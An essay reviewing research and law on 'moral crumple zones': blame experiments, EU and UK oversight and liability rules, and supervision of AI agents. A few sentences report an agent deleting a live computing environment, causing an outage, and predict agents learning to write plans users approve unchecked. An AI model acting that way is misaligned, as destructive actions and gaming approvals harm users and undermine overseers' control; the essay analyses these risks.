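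Avery (2022) coined the term "fumble bias" for a similar pattern in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. When a machine hands control to a person and harm follows, people mostly blame the person, even if the handoff left that person little chance of performing well. In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service each read 16 reports of crashes that followed such a handoff. The reports varied in how out of practice the driver was, how hard the situation was and how soon the crash came. On a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), the average answer was 12.5, and even the report most favorable to the driver averaged below 28. In new groups of 30, the average was 12.5 when the choice was between the driver and the AI's developers, and 15.4 when it was between the driver and the company.

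Some of that blame was reasonable, because in some reports the driver had been back in control for at least half an hour before the crash, and the difficulty of taking over suddenly should have passed. But participants also blamed the driver when the crash came moments after taking over.

Avery's other case was a bail decision. An AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a young Black man where $5,000 would arguably have been more standard, and the judge followed the recommendation. The man spent a long time in jail before the court dismissed the charges, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read this version, and the other half read that a human expert had made the recommendation. On the same kind of scale, with the judge at 0, the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human, so participants put more of the fault on the judge when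 the adviser was a machine. This difference is more useful than the 37.6 alone, which is not obviously unfair because the judge had full authority and faced no emergency.

Avery argues that people look for someone who can be morally at fault. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. Avery doubts Elish's account because ordinary participants have no reason to protect the reputation of a bail algorithm. This is a good objection to the idea that people blame operators to protect technology, but Elish's 2019 definition doesn't depend on that motive.

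In a final experiment with 80 people, Avery gave half of them an explanation of why people perform badly after handoffs. Their average rating was 49.4, almost an equal split, compared with 38.3 for the rest. Avery's explanation was explicit that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it pointed to. Even so, the result suggests that part of the bias comes from not knowing how hard it is to take over from a machine. The Delft participants received no such explanation.

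### What a formal role does to blame

An override can increase the blame a person receives even when the person has no time to use it. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Dinerstein (2024) recounts in *The Illusion of Control* that 136 Norwegians read about a crash in 2035 involving a fully autonomous car that was safer than human drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the others that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. Further experiments found the same pattern for a surgical robot that killed a patient, an AI that missed a tumor on a scan and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's fortune.

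However, in each of these scenarios, participants held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the person using the system, with or without a manual mode. Arguably, they still blamed that person too much. If a car drives better than its owner, letting it drive is the careful choice, and it is hard to see why the option of driving worse should count against the owner. Yet in an experiment with 454 Americans, a manual mode increased the owner's blame even when the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a human.

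These results differ from Avery's and the Delft team's partly because the cars were fully autonomous, so nobody had agreed to supervise them. The question people were asked also matters, because they may expect a company to pay for the damage without thinking it more guilty than the driver. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lima and others in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

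People seem to be blamed even when they have very little control. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants tended to see a person as a significant cause of harm if they thought that person had even minimal control over an AI's behavior. The medical vignettes in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) also support this. In them, an AI tool that sorted emergency patients by urgency wrongly gave one patient low priority, and the patient died. In the first experiment, 260 participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it. The nurse was in the loop (required to authorize each decision), on the loop (stepping in only when necessary), or out of the loop (with no control once the system was running).

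Participants judged the nurse in the loop and the nurse on the loop about equally, although regulators and scholars treat the distinction as important. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the nurse's ratings by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. It changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73 standard deviations. The ratings of the AI stayed about the same throughout.

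The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. In the good version, the system responded to the reasons that people would consider decisive, and someone involved understood its abilities and limits. A poor design increased the blame on the IT staff and the board, which counts against Elish's account. But it had no detectable effect on the blame for the nurse, which supports her account, because participants apparently made no allowance for the difficulty of working with a badly designed tool.

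People who do the supervising themselves may be more sensitive to how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever the participant did. Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, but having two options instead of six made no significant difference. Those with one action did not hold the developer any more responsible. Some responsibility therefore seemed to disappear instead of moving to the developer, which looks more like a responsibility gap than a moral crumple zone. However, the experiment measured the supervisors' own feelings, and an onlooker might still have blamed them.

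### What invented cases leave out

Most of these experiments test Elish's claim that blame concentrates on the operator. None can show that real operators have limited control, because the experimenters write the amount of control into the story. They only partly test her claim about shielding. A machine or manufacturer can get a lower blame rating when a human is present, but that does not show whether a company kept its customers or avoided a lawsuit.

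The evidence on Elish's structural claim is mixed. The operators in these stories have almost no personality or history, so participants must be reacting mainly to their position, as she would expect. But she also argues that press coverage plays a large part in directing blame at operators, and participants often favored the machine without reading any coverage. The press may therefore strengthen a tendency people already have. Formal rules probably matter too, since some of the Delft participants cited the car's manual to justify blaming the driver.

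The way researchers ask about blame can also change the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes Joo's experiments on AIs that seem human-like. Participants gave the company less blame when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Avery's main scale had the same drawback, because assigning more fault to the driver meant assigning less to the AI. The lower machine ratings in Awad's experiments are more convincing because participants rated each driver separately.

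Most participants were volunteers recruited online, and Awad's results show how much the sample can matter. Many also had little experience of the technology. In the Delft experiment, 201 of the 250 participants had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that after a real crash, emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders would also affect people's judgments. They reply that hypothetical cases are a better guide to how people judge others than to how they would act themselves. That is plausible, but it does not account for the effects of months of news coverage.

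The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to a legal setting. They taught 199 American mock jurors the legal meaning of fault and asked them to divide it among a victim, the user of a generative AI system, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed an attention check in both cases they judged, 69 gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

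With the AI excluded, the user or the victim took on some of its share of the blame in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed it. That figure overstates the shift towards users and victims, because it includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for this, the shift remained in 26 of 95 responses. One juror first gave the victim 10 percent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. With the AI excluded, the same juror gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share fell even though the 15 percent given to its own product had to be reassigned.

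Under Elish's theory, we would expect the user to absorb blame, but not the victim, who was not operating anything. The users also only partly resemble her operators, because they prompted an AI rather than monitoring one. Each mock juror decided alone after reading a one-paragraph story, whereas the jury in the Tesla case had sat through a trial.

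## Human oversight rules and liability law

Elish wrote about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability. Lawyers and policy researchers have since used her idea to criticize the law, mainly human oversight rules. These are laws and policies that require a person to supervise an automated system or make its final decisions. Legislators adopt them to protect the public from bad automated decisions, but the critics think the rules can fail to protect anyone and still leave the supervisor to take the blame.

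### How an oversight rule can create a crumple zone

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The weakest rules restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so on a literal reading, a clerk who clicks "approve" would satisfy them. Others require that a person be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of them define it. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required.

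Green then argues that people usually can't oversee algorithms reliably. Police officers in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. Explaining an algorithm's output to its users can make them trust its mistakes more. Green also sees a contradiction in relying on staff to catch an algorithm's errors when the agency adopted it because it predicts better than they do. However, in one evaluation, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes.

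Finally, the supervisor's presence moves responsibility away from the people who built and chose the system. Green's main example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and all three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they put a tool known to perform badly on Black faces into a largely Black city.

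The Detroit case shows powerful people using an operator's mistake to defend a technology. It is weaker evidence against oversight rules, because detectives would have handled the arrest even without such rules. The city also faced consequences. In 2024 it paid the man $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed to restrict how its police use facial recognition.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain in *Humans in the Loop* why a company might want a powerless supervisor even when no rule requires one. If courts hold liable whoever was involved at the moment of harm, designers gain from having a human there, even if that human can't change anything. The law professors suggest that Elish's term could as easily be "legal crumple zone".

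Other laws also give companies a reason to involve a human. In the United States, software that supports a diagnosis can often avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration if a health professional can check the basis for its recommendations. The Duke University team behind Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified. But Crootof and colleagues also found laws that discourage companies from involving a human.

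Who avoids liability also depends on whom the operator works for. In most legal systems, employers must pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. A finding that a nurse was negligent therefore usually costs the hospital money and helps the company that made the system. The nurse can still lose a job or a license, or face criminal charges, as the Uber safety driver Rafaela Vasquez did.

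### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known human oversight rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The company that develops such a system (the "provider") must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

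Article 26 addresses part of an earlier criticism. Crootof and colleagues warned that the 2021 draft, which did not require deployers to train overseers or give them authority, might leave overseers to take the blame. The final law requires both, so an organization that appoints an untrained junior employee with no power to object would break it. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it.

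The protection against overwork is weaker, because neither article limits how many decisions one person may review or sets how long a review should take. Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, because the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system, according to studies Green cites.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an employee who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing AI system and approves its mistaken decisions to freeze customers' accounts. Over an eight-hour day, that would leave 96 seconds for each proposal. The book concludes that the employee's approval does not transfer the company's legal accountability. Oversight under Article 14 is a safety control, while the company remains answerable under data protection law. The approvals are evidence that the company designed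 its oversight badly.

The EU AI Act places its duties and fines on providers and deployers. An overseer has no personal duty under it unless they are also the deployer, as a doctor in a solo practice might be. Overseers are still subject to other laws, and their employers can still discipline them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. Article 14 thus creates a standard that others can accuse the overseer of failing to meet, even though it doesn't make the overseer liable.

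None of this has reached a court, because Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reported. The start date is now August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

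### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does not settle who compensates an injured person. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does so for defective products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The revised directive makes this easier in cases involving AI. It states explicitly that software is a product, and it lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules address the lack of evidence that often defeated lawsuits against autopilot makers.

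The most important provision for an operator, which the EU kept from the 1985 directive, is that a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. Under this rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position in *Benavides v. Tesla* would owe the victims all of their compensation instead of a third, and could then try to recover some from the driver.

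A manufacturer still owes nothing under the directive if it persuades a court that the operator's error was the only cause, as Airbus tried to do in Paris. Operators who are themselves injured can lose some or all of their compensation if they were partly at fault, and victims can still sue operators for negligence under national law. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A person wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm would have to rely on other laws, although these are among the decisions that Article 14 is meant to cover.

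### A law that excuses the operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the operator directly by creating the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control a vehicle but is not doing so because an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. That person is not guilty of offenses, such as speeding or dangerous driving, that result from how the vehicle drives itself. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorization. Under a separate 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

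The immunity ends if the vehicle prompts the user to take over and the user fails to do so in time. This brings back the handoff problem, so Parliament required that the warning give the user enough time to prepare and that the vehicle be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The immunity also covers only how the vehicle drives, so the user is still responsible for matters such as insurance.

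A more important limit is that the Act authorizes only vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. A driver using a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot gets no immunity, and neither does a safety driver testing an unauthorized car, as Vasquez was. The Act therefore protects only people who have no duty to watch the road. This distinction is sensible because someone monitoring a car has at least some control over it, but it would leave most of the operators Elish discusses unprotected. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so its protection is still largely untested.

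Clinicians have no comparable immunity. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue that the way AI is usually used in medicine reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on its recommendations but leaves the clinician legally accountable for the result. They describe a risk and do not count lawsuits, but the law gives reason for concern. Crootof and colleagues think that a physician who follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the algorithm's developer, though the law is unsettled. Overriding an algorithm can also be risky. Many US states require doctors to consult a scoring system before prescribing opioids, and a doctor who prescribes to a patient flagged as high-risk may face prosecution. Alternatively, the developer can accept the liability. The maker of IDx-DR, which diagnoses patients without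 a clinician's judgment, carries malpractice insurance for this reason.

### Supervising AI agents

In 2026 researchers applied these arguments to AI agents, which take a goal in plain language, plan the steps and carry them out using other software. An agent's user is often its only supervisor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, and they produce plans and records faster than anyone can check them. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to recognize mistakes. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to write plans that users will approve without checking.

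The last of these steps is a prediction, and some of the evidence for the others comes from older kinds of automation or from users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as having users record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and planting known errors to test whether users are still paying attention. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could use in performance reviews. After an accident, a company could also use the records as evidence against the user.

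In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users of agents risk becoming moral crumple zones. They studied a computational biology lab that was testing agents on analyzing flies' movements. One scientist described how an agent might move data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label can then shift by one video frame, even though the code runs and the graph looks plausible. A scientist who approved that graph would have had little practical chance of catching the error, despite having a formal opportunity to do so.

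Approving each step separately does not solve this. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes a thirteen-hour outage after an agent chose to delete and recreate a live computing environment. A log can record a user's approval of dozens of steps without establishing that anyone agreed to the result.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, place the problem in a longer history of industrial accidents. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They argue that AI developers test how well their models perform but leave the safety of the whole system to its users. They write that if a medical chatbot recommends a drug that could harm the patient, people will blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. Their solution comes from safety engineering, which tries to remove a hazard from the design before relying on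 a person to guard against it. But the nurse is an illustration, and Elish also uses two of their three main accidents, the Uber crash and Flight 447, so the paper extends her theory to AI without testing it on new cases.

Companies that use agents often hear that every agent should have a named human owner. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests checking whether such a person has real authority by looking for a single instance of them overruling a decision. Passi and Singh also think appointing someone is not enough. They want organizations to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its access to other systems or demand that it redo its work.

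But leaving the role unassigned could be worse. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that without explicit accountability for each role, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. These positions are compatible because the effect of naming an owner depends largely on who is named. A manager who decides what an agent may do and can shut it down has considerable control, and naming that manager may protect the employees who approve the agent's individual steps. Naming one of those employees as the "owner" would instead expose that person to more blame.

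### The case for holding operators responsible

One good reason to hold operators responsible is that people are more careful when they have to answer for the result. For example, 14 CFR 91.3 gives pilots a strong reason to stay alert. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Another is that the operator may be the last person able to prevent the harm, and no designer can foresee every situation.

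Victims also need someone to hold accountable. The operator is usually easy to identify, but a design fault may be the responsibility of any of several suppliers and may take years of expert work to prove, as the Flight 447 case showed.

The most serious worry is that excusing operators would leave nobody responsible. If "the computer recommended it" were a good excuse, officials could avoid blame for a cruel decision by having an algorithm recommend it first. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues also suggested that responsibility doesn't automatically pass to the developer when the operator is excused. Holding the operator responsible at least prevents a responsibility gap.

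These arguments for holding operators responsible are strong when operators can control what happens, but much weaker when they have no real control, because fear of punishment cannot help someone notice a fault that no screen displays. The students in the flight experiment had accurate instruments to check the automation against, so being careful could make a difference. Britain's insurance scheme shows that victims can be paid even when the operator is not at fault. Liability also encourages manufacturers to be careful, and they can fix a design for everyone who uses it.

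Crootof and colleagues reasonably propose that a person can legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. This is close to the usual philosophical view, which Faas and colleagues summarize as requiring both a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. Their standard would excuse a reviewer who has 96 seconds to judge a complicated file, but not a driver who looks at a phone when watching the road would have prevented the crash.

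Meeting the standard would change how organizations work. Authority means an overseer can reject a recommendation or stop the system without being punished for the delay. Time means limited caseloads and regular breaks from reviewing. Information has to include evidence the overseer can check independently, because an agent's own summary may leave out the mistake. Training has to cover the system's typical failures and should include regular practice at doing the work without AI.

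Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They would also divide the work among several people, with some reviewing individual cases and others looking for patterns across many. Green goes further. He would require a government agency to show that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. An agency that could not do both would have to give up the algorithm or change how it planned to use it.

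Either approach would cost money, and careful review uses up some of the savings that made automation attractive. Organizations therefore have a reason to prefer nominal oversight, unless the law makes them pay when it fails.
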